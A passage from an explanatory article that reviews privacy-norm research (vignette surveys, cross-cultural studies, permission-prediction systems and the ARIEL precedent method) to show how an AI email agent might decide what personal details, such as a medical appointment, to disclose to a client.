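The recipient affected acceptance more than any other feature. With the other features held constant, the odds that a participant accepted a flow were about 26 times as high for a partner as for a visitor. Participants were no more likely to accept a flow to a neighbour than to a visitor. Stating a purpose raised the odds by only about half. The recipient also mattered most when the data went to organisations. People were much more willing to share data with a voice app that needed it, such as an email app that reads messages aloud,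 than with an unrelated app or an advertiser.

How sensitive a fact sounds was a less reliable guide. In a preliminary survey, 23 people rated medical diagnoses as one of the most sensitive types of data, at 4.1 out of 5, and sleeping hours as one of the least, at 2.6. Yet when the recipient was a person, the odds of acceptance were about two and a half times as high for a diagnosis as for sleeping hours. Perhaps participants thought their families had a reason to know about an illness but not about their sleeping hours. An agent that ranked facts by sensitivity alone would wrongly expect users to be more willing to share their sleeping hours than a diagnosis with another person.

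None of the ten kinds of person was a client or other business contact, so the agent has to reason about its email from the nearest cases in these data. Acceptance fell as relationships became more distant, and most clients are more like visitors than partners.

Vignettes are also short, and people fill in the missing details themselves. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018) notes that participants who read the word "thermostat" may have pictured different devices, including some that don't exist. The word "client" would be even more ambiguous, since one person might picture a friend of ten years and another a stranger from a large company. Some of the disagreement in such a survey would come from people picturing different situations, which a fuller description could reduce, and the rest would come from real differences between people.

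### Turning ratings into a rule

An agent can't decide whether to share information from an average rating of 3.4 alone. Abdi and colleagues dropped the neutral ratings, divided the rest into acceptable and unacceptable, and searched for simple rules that held in about two-thirds of cases. These included that sharing with a partner is acceptable, which was true of 70.6% of the ratings, and that sharing bank details with other people is unacceptable, which was true of 87.0%. They found no such rule for medical diagnoses, presumably because acceptability depended too much on the recipient.

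In *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) asked 451 current students and recent graduates yes-or-no questions about sharing information at universities. A typical question was whether a professor may share a student's attendance record with the head of department if the student is doing badly. Of about 28,000 possible questions, the researchers kept the 1,411 that made sense and divided them among the respondents so that about 30 people answered each one. According to *Learning Privacy Expectations by Crowdsourcing Contextual Informational Norms*, a blog post about the study, respondents strongly approved of a professor sending a student's attendance record to a graduate school with the student's permission. They strongly opposed a teaching assistant telling classmates the grades of a student who was doing badly.

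The researchers gave each flow an approval score, the percentage of answers that were "yes". At a threshold of 50%, 315 of the 1,411 flows counted as approved, but at 66%, only 115 did. Whether the other 200 counted as approved therefore depended on which threshold the researchers chose.

Shvartzshnaider and colleagues compared thresholds by counting how often the resulting rules disagreed with individual respondents. The count was lowest for thresholds between 40% and 60%. This is what one would expect, because following the majority on each question leaves the fewest people on the losing side. But the count treats both errors as equally bad. Let D be the cost of an unwanted disclosure and W the cost of an unwanted withholding. If a share p of people approve of a flow, allowing it does less harm on average than blocking it when

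p > D / (D + W)

If wrongly disclosing something is as bad as wrongly withholding it, the agent should disclose when the probability that the user would want it disclosed is above one half. The threshold rises to two-thirds if wrongly disclosing is twice as bad, and to 90% if it is nine times as bad. A two-thirds threshold is therefore suitable for playlists but probably too lax for fertility treatment.

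Rules taken from surveys can also conflict. Respondents approved of a professor sharing a test result with a teaching assistant but not with other students, and a teaching assistant may also be a student. Of the 1,096 flows that failed the 50% threshold, the approved rules still allowed 138 because one person could hold two roles. The agent would face this problem if the client were also the user's friend. Approval of each step in a chain also doesn't imply approval of skipping a step. At the 66% threshold, a teaching assistant could report a struggling student's attendance to the professor, and the professor could report it to the head of department, but only 17% of respondents approved of the teaching assistant reporting it directly to the head. So even if the user would tell a colleague about the clinic, and would let the colleague explain her absence to the client, the agent can't conclude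 that it may tell the client directly.

### An assistant that checks each field before filling it

Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues built a form-filling assistant that combines most of these steps. They described it in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024), and published the work in 2025 as *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants*. The assistant holds 51 kinds of information about an invented person, such as a date of birth and a Social Security number, and fills in online forms, such as those for opening a bank account or subscribing to a clothes shop's newsletter.

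Their best designs divide the work between two calls to a language model. For each field, a *supervisor* writes an "information flow card" with the features of the flow, reasons about whether the field is necessary under the norms of that context, and decides whether to fill it, leave it blank or ask the user. A *filler* then completes the approved fields and never sees the others, so it can't be manipulated into answering them.

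The researchers derived the norms by asking eight people to rate how necessary each kind of information was for each of 14 types of form. They counted an item as necessary only if none of the eight disagreed. Where they found a relevant law, they used it instead of the ratings. They then measured *leakage*, the share of fields that the assistant filled in but should have left blank, and *utility*, the share of required fields that it filled in correctly.

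With Google's Gemini Ultra, a single model instructed to withhold anything inappropriate had 21% leakage and 79% utility. The version with a supervisor and flow cards had 1% leakage and 86% utility. A supervisor that gave only a verdict, without a card, did nearly as well, with 3% leakage and 82% utility, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having a separate check.

The weaker models also improved, but sometimes lost utility. When Google's Gemma 2 27B worked alone, it filled in every field it should have left blank. With a supervisor and flow cards, it filled in none of them, but its utility dropped from 90% to 66%. All these models are now well out of date, so the comparison between designs is more useful than the scores.

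A form is also an easier case than an email, because it lists what the recipient wants and each field is either filled or blank. The client has sent no form, so the agent has to decide whether the client wants a reason for the change, and how much detail to give if it includes one. The researchers also limited their invented people to residents of the United States, because norms differ between countries.

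### When the norm is wrong for this user

Suppose a vignette study of emails like the one to the client found that 95% of people would accept "a conflict", 70% would accept "a medical appointment" and 10% would accept the name of the clinic (the figures are invented). If the agent may disclose any detail that at least two-thirds of people accept, it can mention "a medical appointment". But if it did so for a thousand users, it would reveal more than they wanted for about 300 of them.

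Those 300 would be the same people each time. If this user is one of them, the agent will make the same mistake whenever a doctor's appointment clashes with a meeting, and a bigger survey would only measure the 70% more precisely. Flemings and colleagues found that language models predicted individual answers much better when given the person's own earlier decisions than when given general norms.

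The safer wording has this problem too. The 95% who would accept "a conflict" include people who would rather say a little more, such as the user whose client went through the same treatment last year. Vignette studies measure whether people find an information flow acceptable, and someone can accept several versions of a message while clearly preferring one.

The agent should store the share of people who find a disclosure acceptable, not only the majority view. A norm stored as "medical appointments: acceptable" doesn't distinguish a 70% majority from a 99% one. If the agent has stored the 70% figure, it can start with a 30% chance that this user would object to the word "medical" and revise that estimate as it learns more about her. It should also record where the share came from, since a figure measured for clients deserves more trust than one the agent has extrapolated from partners,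 neighbours and visitors.

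## Allowing for differences between cultures

Survey results on what people accept describe only the people surveyed. Abdi and colleagues surveyed people in the United Kingdom about voice assistants, and Tran and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users in the United States. If the user with the clinic appointment lives in Germany and her client lives in Singapore, those results may not apply to either of them.

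### How much a country predicts

For *Cross-Cultural Privacy Prediction* (2017), Li, Kobsa and colleagues surveyed 9,625 people in Australia, Canada, China, Germany, India, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant read six of 192 scenarios in which an organisation collected personal data, and said whether each was acceptable. In one scenario, a company that offers free services used the participant's purchase history to work out their buying behaviour.

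The researchers then trained decision trees, which classify cases by applying a series of simple tests, to predict the answers from people's demographics, their attitudes to privacy and the details of the scenario. Adding culture raised the share of answers predicted correctly from 76.2% to 76.8%.

Li and colleagues still consider culture important, because cultural variables were among the most informative when they assessed each predictor separately. But none of the predictors helped much. A decision tree that used only demographics was right 74.5% of the time, and its scores match those of a model that gives the same answer to every question. An agent that learned the user's country would guess slightly better but still often be wrong.

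### Disagreement about individualism

Many researchers who compare countries use the cultural dimensions that Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, developed from surveys of IBM employees in the 1960s and 1970s. Privacy researchers most often use *individualism*, a preference for a loosely knit society in which people look after themselves and their immediate families. Its opposite is collectivism. Another dimension, *uncertainty avoidance*, is how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity. According to Li and colleagues, 93 countries have a score on each dimension.

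Researchers disagree about whether people in more individualistic countries are more or less concerned about privacy. Li and colleagues cite a study by Milberg and colleagues that found more concern and another by Bellman and colleagues that found less. An agent therefore can't use the individualism score for a user's country as a general guide to adjusting its drafts for privacy.

In *A Cross-Cultural Perspective on the Privacy Calculus*, Trepte, Reinecke and colleagues (2017) surveyed 1,550 people in Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and China, and looked separately at how they weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing things on social networks. People from collectivist countries gave more weight to both the social rewards and the risks. This might explain some of the conflicting results, since giving more weight to both could lead to more disclosure or less.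 Uncertainty avoidance had a clearer effect, with people from high-scoring countries giving more weight to risks and less to rewards.

However, China was the only clearly collectivist country in that survey, and only 165 of the respondents were from there. The apparent effect of collectivism could come from some other difference between Chinese social media users and the other four groups.

Gerdon (2024), in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, asked whether people in more individualistic countries want more control over their data. He surveyed about 1,700 people in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom in December 2022, and about 1,800 in May 2023. The United Kingdom scores highest of the three on individualism and Spain lowest. Respondents rated scenarios such as university researchers using patient records to study diseases. Some scenarios required the person's agreement first.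 Others let the researchers go ahead unless the person objected, and some of these also required an ethics committee's approval.

Neither survey clearly showed British respondents preferring prior agreement more strongly than Spanish respondents, a difference that would be expected if individualism made people want control. In the first, neither group distinguished much between agreeing beforehand and being able to object, and the British respondents were the most accepting overall. The second fitted the expected pattern slightly better.

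Gerdon instead found more specific differences. For example, German respondents were relatively reluctant to let public agencies use data. Health data ranked at or near the top for acceptability in all three countries, even though many people would call them especially sensitive. But the data were to be used for research or public planning, so this result doesn't suggest that users would want an agent to tell a client about a clinic visit. Two results held fairly consistently across the three countries. People were more accepting when they trusted the recipient and when they considered the data less sensitive. An agent could learn whom its user trusts and which data she considers sensitive without knowing where she lives.

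Three countries are too few to rule out an effect of individualism, because they also differ in their laws, economies and much else. But the evidence is too inconsistent for an agent to reword an email based on a country's individualism score.

### When a detail matters more in one country

Culture may more strongly influence how much particular details of a situation matter. Li and colleagues estimated how changing one detail of a scenario affects the odds that people accept data collection, and how that effect varies with a country's individualism. The table compares their estimates for the United States and China.

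| Change in the scenario | Odds of acceptance in the United States | Odds of acceptance in China |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation uses the data to make decisions for the person autonomously, rather than as she agreed | 89% lower | 51% lower |
| Sharing saves her time or money, rather than bringing no other benefit | 58% higher | 142% higher |
| Sharing benefits the community, rather than bringing no other benefit | 24% higher | 128% higher |
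| Her employer collects the data, rather than a company offering free services | 24% lower | 5% lower |
| She provides her medical history from a mobile device, rather than a computer | 43% lower | 6% lower |

The first row matters most for AI agents. Suppose half the people in each country would accept a use of their data that they had agreed to. If the organisation instead used the data to make decisions for them, acceptance would fall to about 10% in the United States and 33% in China. The participants answered years before today's agents existed, though, and may have imagined something quite different.

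The estimates also assume that the effect of each detail changes smoothly with a country's individualism score. They describe a trend across eight countries, so they may not fit a particular country well.

In a doctoral dissertation, *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Contextual Information Norms in Users' Privacy Decision-Making*, lead researcher Yao Li later extended this work to sharing between people. It adds studies of how other people's sharing influences what users disclose on social networks, and of how users respond to friend requests. Li concludes that norms for particular contexts vary between countries, especially between individualistic and collectivistic ones. Gerdon's results don't directly contradict this, since his three European countries differ much less from one another than the United States and China do. But they suggest that individualism is a poor guide to smaller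 cultural differences.

Most of this evidence comes from surveys, but *Privacy Protection and Self-Disclosure Across Societies*, by Liang, Shen and Fu, examined what people did. They compared privacy settings with location sharing in a random sample of 3.3 million Twitter accounts from more than 100 societies. They concluded that privacy settings encouraged sharing more in collectivistic societies than in individualistic ones. If that also holds for private messages, a promise of confidentiality could matter more to some users than to others. But people choose their own settings, so those who protect their accounts may differ in other ways from those who don't.

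### Why people confide in friends

Several studies have found that East Asians disclose less about themselves than Westerners do. In *Relational Mobility Explains Between- and Within-Culture Differences in Self-Disclosure to Close Friends*, Schug, Yuki and Maddux (2010) proposed that the difference comes from *relational mobility*, which is how easily people in a society or setting can form new relationships and leave old ones. Where friends can easily drift away, people have to work to keep them, and confiding a secret shows commitment. Where relationships are stable, confiding a secret does less to strengthen them and is riskier, because someone who loses her friends' good opinion will find it hard to make new ones.

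Researchers asked 74 students in Japan and 93 in the United States how likely they would be to tell their closest friend five things, including their biggest secret and their greatest failure. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Japanese students averaged 3.46 and the Americans 4.15. The students also rated how easily the people around them could meet others and choose whom to spend time with. When the researchers took these ratings into account, country no longer had a statistically significant effect on how likely students were to confide in their closest friend.

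A second survey, of 94 students in Japan, found the same pattern within one country. Students who had recently made more new acquaintances were somewhat more willing to confide in a friend (a correlation of 0.22), apparently because they were keener to strengthen their relationships by confiding.

The American students were also more willing to confide in their families, but this had no clear connection with relational mobility (how easily people around them could change relationships). The studies were small, relied on students' reports about themselves, and can't show that mobility caused the disclosure.

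This theory is attractive for an agent because it is based on the user's relationships rather than her nationality. A freelancer whose clients come and go may want to explain herself to keep their goodwill, while a supplier in the same city who works in a small, close-knit industry may have more to fear from gossip. This is an analogy, though, since Schug and colleagues did not study clients, and a reason for moving a meeting is much less intimate than a person's biggest secret.

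### How much detail to give in front of the boss

In *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!*, Warin, Tang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the agent's problem by asking people how much detail an assistant should give. They surveyed 944 people in Germany and Singapore who had a job, owned a smart speaker and lived with a partner. Participants imagined the speaker talking to them at home, either alone or with their partner or a friend, and in their private office, either alone or with a coworker or their boss. Each participant first named a real person for each role and answered 18 questions about how close they were, and the scenarios then used those names.

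Each participant answered four of 12 scenarios about money, location, health and social life, choosing one of three increasingly detailed replies in each. For instance, if they asked the speaker to pay their children's allowance, it could confirm the transfer, state the amount, or state the amount and the account numbers. In four of the scenarios, the speaker exposed an untruth. In one of these, the user turned down a restaurant invitation by claiming to have other plans, and the speaker revealed that she was free.

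Warin and colleagues estimated how each change affected the odds of choosing a more detailed reply. The last column of the table converts their odds ratios into probabilities, assuming a starting probability of 50%.

| Change | Odds ratio | What a 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A coworker is present instead of the partner | 0.83 | 45% |
| The boss is present instead of the partner | 0.70 | 41% |
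| The topic is health instead of bus times | 0.20 | 17% |
| The topic is money instead of bus times | 0.15 | 13% |
| The speaker exposes an untruth (in Germany) | 0.41 | 29% |
| The participant lives in Singapore instead of Germany (no untruth involved) | 1.25 | 56% |

Country made about as much difference as replacing the partner with a coworker, and far less than changing the topic. Part of the topic's effect may come from how the researchers wrote the replies, because the most detailed reply about a bus reveals much less than an account number does. Even so, knowing the topic would help an agent more than knowing the country.

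The figures for coworkers and bosses already account for how close participants were to each person. At the same level of closeness, participants treated a friend much like a partner, but they still preferred the speaker to say less in front of their boss. Greater closeness made participants in both countries more willing to accept detail, and this effect was slightly stronger in Singapore. The survey did not include clients, but if they are like bosses in this respect, a friendly relationship with a client would only partly remove the user's reasons for reserve.

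The gap between the countries was wider when the speaker exposed an untruth. German participants' odds of choosing a more detailed reply were then about 40% lower than Singaporeans', compared with about 20% lower otherwise. Participants in both countries disliked being exposed. If the user has told her client that she will be travelling on Thursday, even the words "medical appointment" in the email would reveal that she lied. The agent should therefore check what she has told the client before it gives a reason.

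### What the AI models chose

Warin and colleagues gave the same scenarios to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and told them which country the user lived in. Like the participants, the models chose less detail at work than at home, and least in front of the boss. But changing the country made no statistically significant difference to any model's choices. This table gives the most common choices in four of the situations.

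| Situation | People in Singapore | People in Germany | Models, for both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the allowance, alone at home | High detail | Low detail | Medium detail |
| Medicine reminder, coworker present | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Medicine reminder, boss present | Low | Medium | Low |
| Exercise reminder, coworker present | Low | High | Low (GPT and DeepSeek), medium (Claude) |

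Singaporeans preferred more detail overall, but the last two rows show the reverse. These rows are weaker evidence than the overall trend because the most common choice may have led by only a small margin. Still, an agent that assumed every Singaporean user was more open could misjudge what a user would want to share about their health at work, which is the subject of the email to the client.

The models used much the same standard of privacy for both countries, but the results don't clearly support the researchers' conclusion that the models apply a Western standard everywhere. For example, when the user was alone at home and paying the allowance, the models' usual choice matched neither the Germans' nor the Singaporeans'. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 are also long out of date.

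The models then wrote their own replies. Claude often suggested sending a notification to the user's phone, which some participants had also wanted. GPT sometimes announced that the user had no appointments, just after she had given an appointment as her excuse.

### What newer models know about other countries

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested newer models on many more societies. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in 10 situations (150 scenarios). They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

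The scenarios concern everyday behaviour such as talking, kissing and reading a newspaper, so they relate only indirectly to disclosure. A model could misjudge where people find kissing acceptable and still know what they tell their clients. But an agent that relies on a model's general knowledge of a country should take the results seriously.

The models underestimated the differences between societies, which were on average only 43% to 49% as large in their estimates as in reality. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting. For each scenario, the researchers correlated a model's estimates with the survey ratings across societies, and the average correlation ranged from 0.23 for Claude to 0.33 for Gemini. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly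 about norms about vulgarity, which would give the models more to learn from.

Underestimating differences between cultures can change what an agent discloses. Suppose 80% of people in one country would accept an assistant telling a client about their medical appointment, but only 40% in another would. A model that halves the gap would estimate 70% and 50%. If unwanted disclosure is three times as bad as unwanted withholding, the agent should mention the appointment only when acceptance is above 75%. Using the model's estimates, it would tell clients in both countries only that there is "a conflict", though it should have given the medical reason in the first. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and the agent would be undecided in the second country even though most people there object.

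Doubling every difference would fix this example, but it would probably make a real model's estimates worse. The best linear correction multiplies each estimated difference by the correlation divided by the ratio of estimated to real variation. For GPT-5, this is roughly:

0.27 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.55

If GPT-5 places a country 10 points above the average, the best guess is that the country is five or six points above. The model's differences between countries are too small overall, but they are wrong so often that an agent should shrink them further. This is a rough calculation from averages over all 150 scenarios, and the correction would be different for kissing than for talking.

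Prompting the models in local languages helped modestly, raising the average correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 in a smaller test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, but every model still underestimated the differences between societies. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between their ratings in either English or Arabic. An agent therefore can't rely on the language of the user's emails to supply the right norms.

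A model may also too easily abandon a correct answer based on the country when the prompt states a norm that contradicts it. *The Culture Within* (2026) investigates why this happens. A client could state such a norm in an ordinary email, for example by writing that "everyone here says why they are cancelling". The agent should treat this as evidence of what the client expects, not as a reason to reveal more than the user would want.

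### From a country to a person

Using nationality to predict what someone wants is a form of stereotyping, even when the national figures are accurate. Hofstede's dimensions describe societies and, as Li and colleagues point out, are not meant to be psychological traits. Migrants and members of minorities may be especially likely to differ from the national average. They may also never find out why their assistant is so vague or so frank with clients.

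Language models may add their own bias. According to *Whose Norms?* (2026), models give more weight to personal preferences in Western and Latin American settings, and follow cultural expectations more closely in much of Asia and the Middle East. If an agent did the same with privacy, it might respect an American user's wish to keep a medical appointment secret but overrule the same wish from an Indian user. An agent should never let a national norm outweigh what the user has told it.

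An agent that leaves out the user's country may apply a model's inaccurate picture of American norms to everyone. When Eriksson and colleagues asked four models for ratings without naming a society, three gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. These ratings were not particularly close to the ones Americans had given.

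A reasonable compromise is to start from the national figure but give it little weight. Suppose 60% of people in the user's country would accept the words "a medical appointment", and the agent counts this as five observations, three of them acceptances. The user has since refused a similar disclosure four times out of four. The agent now has three acceptances in nine observations, so its estimate falls from 60% to 33%.

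For a user from a country where the figure is 40%, the same four refusals would reduce the estimate to 2/9, or 22%. The two estimates started 20 percentage points apart and are now 11 apart, and the gap will keep shrinking as the agent learns from the users' choices. But if the agent had counted the national figure as 50 observations, the first user's four refusals would leave its estimate at 30/54, or 56%, and it would still predict that she would probably accept a disclosure she had refused every time.

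The agent should give a country's average acceptance rate more weight when people within that country differ less from one another. If nearly everyone there sometimes accepts a disclosure and sometimes refuses it, at about the same rate, the national rate is a good estimate of each person's own and should get a high weight. If some people always accept and others always refuse, the national rate is a poor guide to any one person, and a few of the user's own decisions should outweigh it.

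### When the user and the client come from different cultures

When a user in Germany moves a meeting with a client in Singapore because of a medical appointment, she and the client may have different ideas about how much she should explain. The information is about her, so her preference should decide what the agent may reveal. The client's norms affect how each version of the message would come across, and so what she would gain or lose by sending it. If the client expects a reason, "a conflict" may seem cold, which makes "a medical appointment" more useful to her, though it doesn't make her any more willing to name the clinic. The client's norms can also favor saying less, because some people find it awkward to hear about a business contact's health, even if the contact is happy to discuss it.

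The models tested in *Whose Norms?* gave personal preferences the least weight when the two people came from the same country, and more when they came from different ones. This seems to reflect an assumption that people from the same country know the local norms and follow them. Giving preferences less weight in that case may be reasonable for table manners, but it is a bad rule for medical information, because the user has the same claim to privacy whether her client lives in Berlin or Singapore.

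The client's own messages are better evidence of what they expect than their nationality. If the client has twice moved a meeting and mentioned a dentist or a sick child, they would probably find it normal to hear about a medical appointment. If they have only written that "something came up", the agent can be equally brief.

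## Learning from the user's earlier decisions

Once the user has made a few sharing decisions, the agent has better evidence of what she wants than any survey of people in her country. It can treat those decisions as precedents, and it has to work out which ones are relevant to the email to the client and what they imply. Researchers studied a simpler version of this problem on phones years before people had agents to write their email.

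### Assistants for phone permissions

Phone users decide whether each app may use their location, contacts or other data. In *A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions*, Liu, Andersen and colleagues estimate that an average user has 50 or more apps and may have to make 100 or more permission decisions. Their assistant asked each new user three to five questions, assigned her to a profile of people with similar preferences, and recommended settings based on that profile.

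*Follow My Recommendations* (2016) reports the team's field test with 72 Android users. According to the university's announcement, *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016), 49 used the assistant and 23 did not. Users adopted 78.7% of the recommendations. Daily messages then encouraged them to review their settings, and they changed only 5.1% of the ones they had adopted. The 5.1% figure is better evidence of what they wanted, because the messages gave them a reason to look again, though people often leave defaults alone.

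A permission setting treats every request from an app the same way. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) tried to predict the user's decision on each request separately. They recorded activity on 131 people's phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, they asked each owner whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. Participants wanted to refuse 60% of these requests.

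Android asked once for each combination of app and permission and then reused the answer. For the median participant, this method would have been right 84.6% of the time. The researchers' model also used the circumstances of the request, such as whether the app was visible on the screen and how often the user had refused similar requests. After 12 questions to the user, its median accuracy was 96.8%.

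That average covers two different groups. About half the participants (53%) allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, and reusing their first answer was right 93% of the time. The others changed their answers with the circumstances, and for them Android's method was right only 64% of the time.

Neither assistant could have handled the email to the client, because both worked from a fixed list of permissions. Wijesekera and colleagues covered ten, such as reading text messages, and their model relied heavily on how often the user had refused a particular combination of app, permission and visibility. A new type of data has no refusal rate, so the developers would have to collect more decisions and retrain the model. A language model can at least read a phrase like "appointment at a fertility clinic", which no phone lists as a permission, and compare it with the user's earlier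 decisions.

### Combining the user's history with other people's

Wu, Yang and colleagues took this approach in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant saw 20 scenarios in which the assistant needed data for a task, such as booking a flight, and allowed or refused access to each item. Participants could make a decision permanent ("always" for an approval, "never" for a refusal) or have the assistant check with them again on the next occasion.

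The researchers then built a system to predict these answers from two sources. The first was the user's own history, which they supplied through *in-context learning*. This means putting examples in a language model's prompt so that the model can follow the pattern without retraining. Each example gave the task, the tool requesting the data, the type of data and the user's decision. The prompt also included the user's age group, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy.

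The second source is other people's decisions. *Collaborative filtering*, which shops and streaming services use for recommendations, predicts what someone will choose from the choices of people with similar histories. Wu and colleagues' version learns one list of numbers for each user and one for each request, then combines the two into a score for how likely the user is to allow the request. The score was decisive for 35% of requests, and for those they added the prediction to the language model's prompt as another example. Results got worse when they also added the less certain predictions.

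The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, compared with 84.4% for in-context learning alone and 83.3% for collaborative filtering alone. When it decided only the requests it was confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but its *coverage*, the share of requests it decided without escalating, fell to 25.9%.

Collaborative filtering alone reached 95.8% accuracy at 27.3% coverage, slightly better on both measures. The language model therefore seems to add little on the easiest requests. It is needed for new types of data, where collaborative filtering can't make a prediction because nobody has made a decision about them yet.

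### What an accuracy of 85% is worth

Of the 7,563 decisions in the test, 5,244 were "allow", so a program that shared everything would have scored 69%. It would also have shared all 2,319 items that participants wanted to keep back. Wu and colleagues' system would have shared about 350 of those items, but it would also have withheld nearly 800 that participants were happy to share.

The system improved as it saw more of a person's history.

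| Earlier tasks in the user's history | Accuracy | Share of refused items it would have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% |
| 3–12 | 83.7% | 18.7% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

With no history, the system was less accurate than always sharing, though it protected people much better. The first one to four tasks then raised accuracy by almost 11 points. One task can involve several items of data, so this step represents roughly eight decisions per person. Accuracy had nearly levelled off by the third row, but unwanted disclosures fell by more than a quarter between the third row and the last. A developer who watched only accuracy might stop collecting precedents too early.

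Wu and colleagues also tested the system only against "always" and "never" answers, because these were the decisions that participants wanted the assistant to apply by itself. On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%, so the test left out more than half of their answers, which told the assistant to ask again. The results don't show whether the system could recognise when to ask, in cases like Matt Robb's keyboard sale, which he wanted to approve first.

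Accuracy also varied from person to person, averaging 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of users and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. The worst-predicted users tended to have shorter histories and to make different choices in different areas of life. One participant usually shared data for travel, health and smart-home tasks but refused for social, financial and shopping ones. The system predicted this person's choices correctly 49% of the time, apparently because it applied the pattern from the areas most common in their history to all the others.

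The two groups did not differ significantly in their stated trust in AI or concern about privacy, so an agent couldn't identify the difficult users by asking about their general attitudes. It might do better by tracking its own confidence. In the phone study, 10 of the 131 participants still had decisions that the model was unsure about after 12 questions. The model's median accuracy was 60% for those 10 and 98% for everyone else.

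The recipients in Wu and colleagues' scenarios were mostly software tools that could use the data to complete a task. Participants chose "never" for only 7.7% of health and fitness requests, but the data in those requests went to services such as a hospital booking tool. A hundred approvals of requests like these would still give the agent very little evidence about what the user would tell a client.

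### Approvals the user didn't need to give

Some of a user's earlier decisions are mistakes. Wu and colleagues gave each participant 20 scenarios, including five in which the assistant requested data the task didn't require. They call sharing such data *over-permissioning*. Only 3% of participants never did it, and 90% did it for at least 15.4% of the requests they saw.

Many participants had misunderstood the task. They had also selected the data they thought a task needed, and they agreed to share an item 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, compared with 38% when they recognised that it was unnecessary. Some of that 38% may come from people who didn't mind sharing, particularly when the item was harmless, such as the name of an online workspace.

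A system that learns from these approvals will repeat them, and the test will count each repetition as a correct prediction. For example, suppose the user once approved an email that named her clinic because she thought the client's booking system required a reason. The agent would learn that she is open with clients. For each precedent, the agent should store what the user believed the disclosure was for, if it knows, and it should give less weight to approvals of disclosures the task didn't need.

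### Reasoning from one precedent to another

A prompt full of precedents leaves the language model to decide which of them matter. Flemings and colleagues wanted that step to follow explicit rules, so they designed ARIEL (Agentic Reasoning with Individualized Entailment Logic). It describes every request by the five features of an information flow and then works in four steps:

1. **Rank the features.** A language model sorts the possible values of each feature into levels. Types of data run from least to most sensitive, recipients from most to least trusted, senders from most to least entitled to share, and purposes and conditions from most to least protective. The model bases the levels on the user's own decisions where it can and on general norms elsewhere. It doesn't rank the subject, who is always the user.
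2. **Find close precedents.** ARIEL keeps only the earlier decisions that differ from the new request in at most one feature.
3. **Apply two rules.** An approval carries over if the new request is at the same level or a lower one. A refusal carries over if the new request is at the same level or a higher one.
4. **Vote.** ARIEL follows the majority of the decisions that carry over. If there are none, or the vote is tied, it escalates to the user.

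If R is the new request, R′ is the precedent, and R ≤ R′ means that no feature of R is at a higher level than in R′, the rules are:

approved(R′) and R ≤ R′ ⇒ approve R

refused(R′) and R′ ≤ R ⇒ refuse R

For example, a user who gave a bank her full Social Security number to open an account would presumably be willing to give it part of the number for the same purpose. A user who refused to give a hospital part of the number when booking an appointment would presumably refuse to give it the whole number too.

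### Running the rules on the meeting

Suppose the user has made four earlier decisions (all invented):

- She let the agent tell this client about a dentist's appointment, to explain a change of time.
- She refused to let it tell a colleague about the fertility clinic, to explain a change of time.
- She let it tell her sister about the clinic, to explain a change of time.
- She let it tell her manager about the clinic, to arrange medical leave.

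Suppose also that the model ranks the types of data from least to most sensitive: "a conflict", a dentist's appointment, "a medical appointment" and an appointment at a fertility clinic. It ranks her sister as more trusted than her colleagues, and her colleagues as more trusted than her clients. The agent can then treat each draft of its email as a separate request.

| Draft says | What carries over | Result |
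|---|---|---|
| "A conflict" | The approval for the dentist, which is more sensitive | Share |
| "A medical appointment" | Nothing | Ask the user |
| "An appointment at a fertility clinic" | The refusal for the colleague, whom she trusts more than a client | Don't share |

The sister's approval doesn't help with the third draft, because the user trusts her more than they trust the client. The manager's approval never counts, because both the recipient and the purpose differ.

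The result in the second row depends on a debatable ranking. "A medical appointment" could mean a visit to the dentist, so the model might reasonably have put the two on the same level. The agent would then have applied the dentist approval to the second draft and sent it without asking. Although the decision follows strict rules, its outcome can depend on a language model's guess about the levels.

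A single ranking may also be wrong for some recipients. Flemings and colleagues give the example of someone who considers her income more sensitive than her Social Security number when talking to a parent, but less sensitive when talking to a friend. Similarly, if the client has been through fertility treatment, the user might tell her about the clinic more readily than a colleague whom the user trusts more in other respects.

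ARIEL can also go wrong by relying on general norms about sensitivity. If the model ranked a diagnosis above sleeping hours because it sounds more sensitive, ARIEL would extend an approval for sharing the diagnosis to the sleeping hours, which Abdi and colleagues' participants were less willing to share with other people. And because ARIEL always treats the user as the only subject, it cannot account for her husband's interest in who hears about the clinic.

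### How much of the gain comes from leaving requests undecided

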